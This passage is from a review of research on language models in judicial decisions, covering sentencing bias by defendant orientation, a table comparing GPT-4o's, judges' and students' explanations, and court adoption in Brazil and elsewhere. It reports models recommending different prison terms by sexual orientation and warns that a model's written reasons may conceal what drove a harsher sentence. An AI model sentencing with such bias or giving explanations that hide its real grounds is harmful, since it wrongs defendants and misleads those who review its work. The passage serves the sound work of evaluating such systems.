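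Hu and colleagues did not give the altered cases to judges, so their study cannot show whether models are more biased than people. Not all the models' biases come from court records, since some models responded to the defendant's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom mention. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* examined the same trait in 3,236 answers from six models. On average, the models recommended longer prison terms for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mainly in scenarios where the defendant's orientation was relevant to the story.

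### The reasons behind the decisions

These studies mainly measure what the model or judge decided, while Magis-Bench's examiners give most of their points for the reasons given. The war-crimes experiment asked everyone for a short explanation, though, and Posner and Saran counted what the explanations mentioned.

| | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
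| Mentions the statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
| Mentions policy | 0% | 16% | 63% |
| Average length in words | 145 | 93 | 163 |

Three of the 31 judges recorded a decision that contradicted their explanation, but GPT-4o never did. The other counts are weak evidence of quality, since an explanation can name a precedent and misapply it. Posner and Saran found the judges' and GPT-4o's explanations about equally clear and sophisticated, but they knew which ones GPT-4o had written.

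In the paper's pair of examples, the judge considers the objection that the passage in the precedent was only a side remark, but follows it because the earlier court had researched the point thoroughly. GPT-4o's longer paragraph cites the precedent, summarises what Horvat did and concludes that the conviction should stand, but does not discuss any reason to depart from the precedent. One pair of examples proves little, but counting citations would not reveal this difference.

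Written reasons don't always reveal what drove a decision, either. No judge mentioned sympathy, although it clearly affected their decisions as a group. A grader who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong. The same could happen with a model's judgment that gives a poor defendant a longer prison term and justifies it by the seriousness of the crime.

*JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) adapts language models to reason like individual Hebrew-speaking judges. A model that closely imitates one judge would probably also copy that judge's blind spots.

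Suttle's *Judge Dread?* reports that several countries have introduced or are testing language models to support judicial decisions. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* says that Brazil, with an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, is increasingly using AI in its courts. But no court appears to have published a controlled evaluation of a drafting tool, or a blind comparison of its judges' judgments with a model's. The closest studies are the Indian survey of opinions and the Polish experiment, which was not blind.
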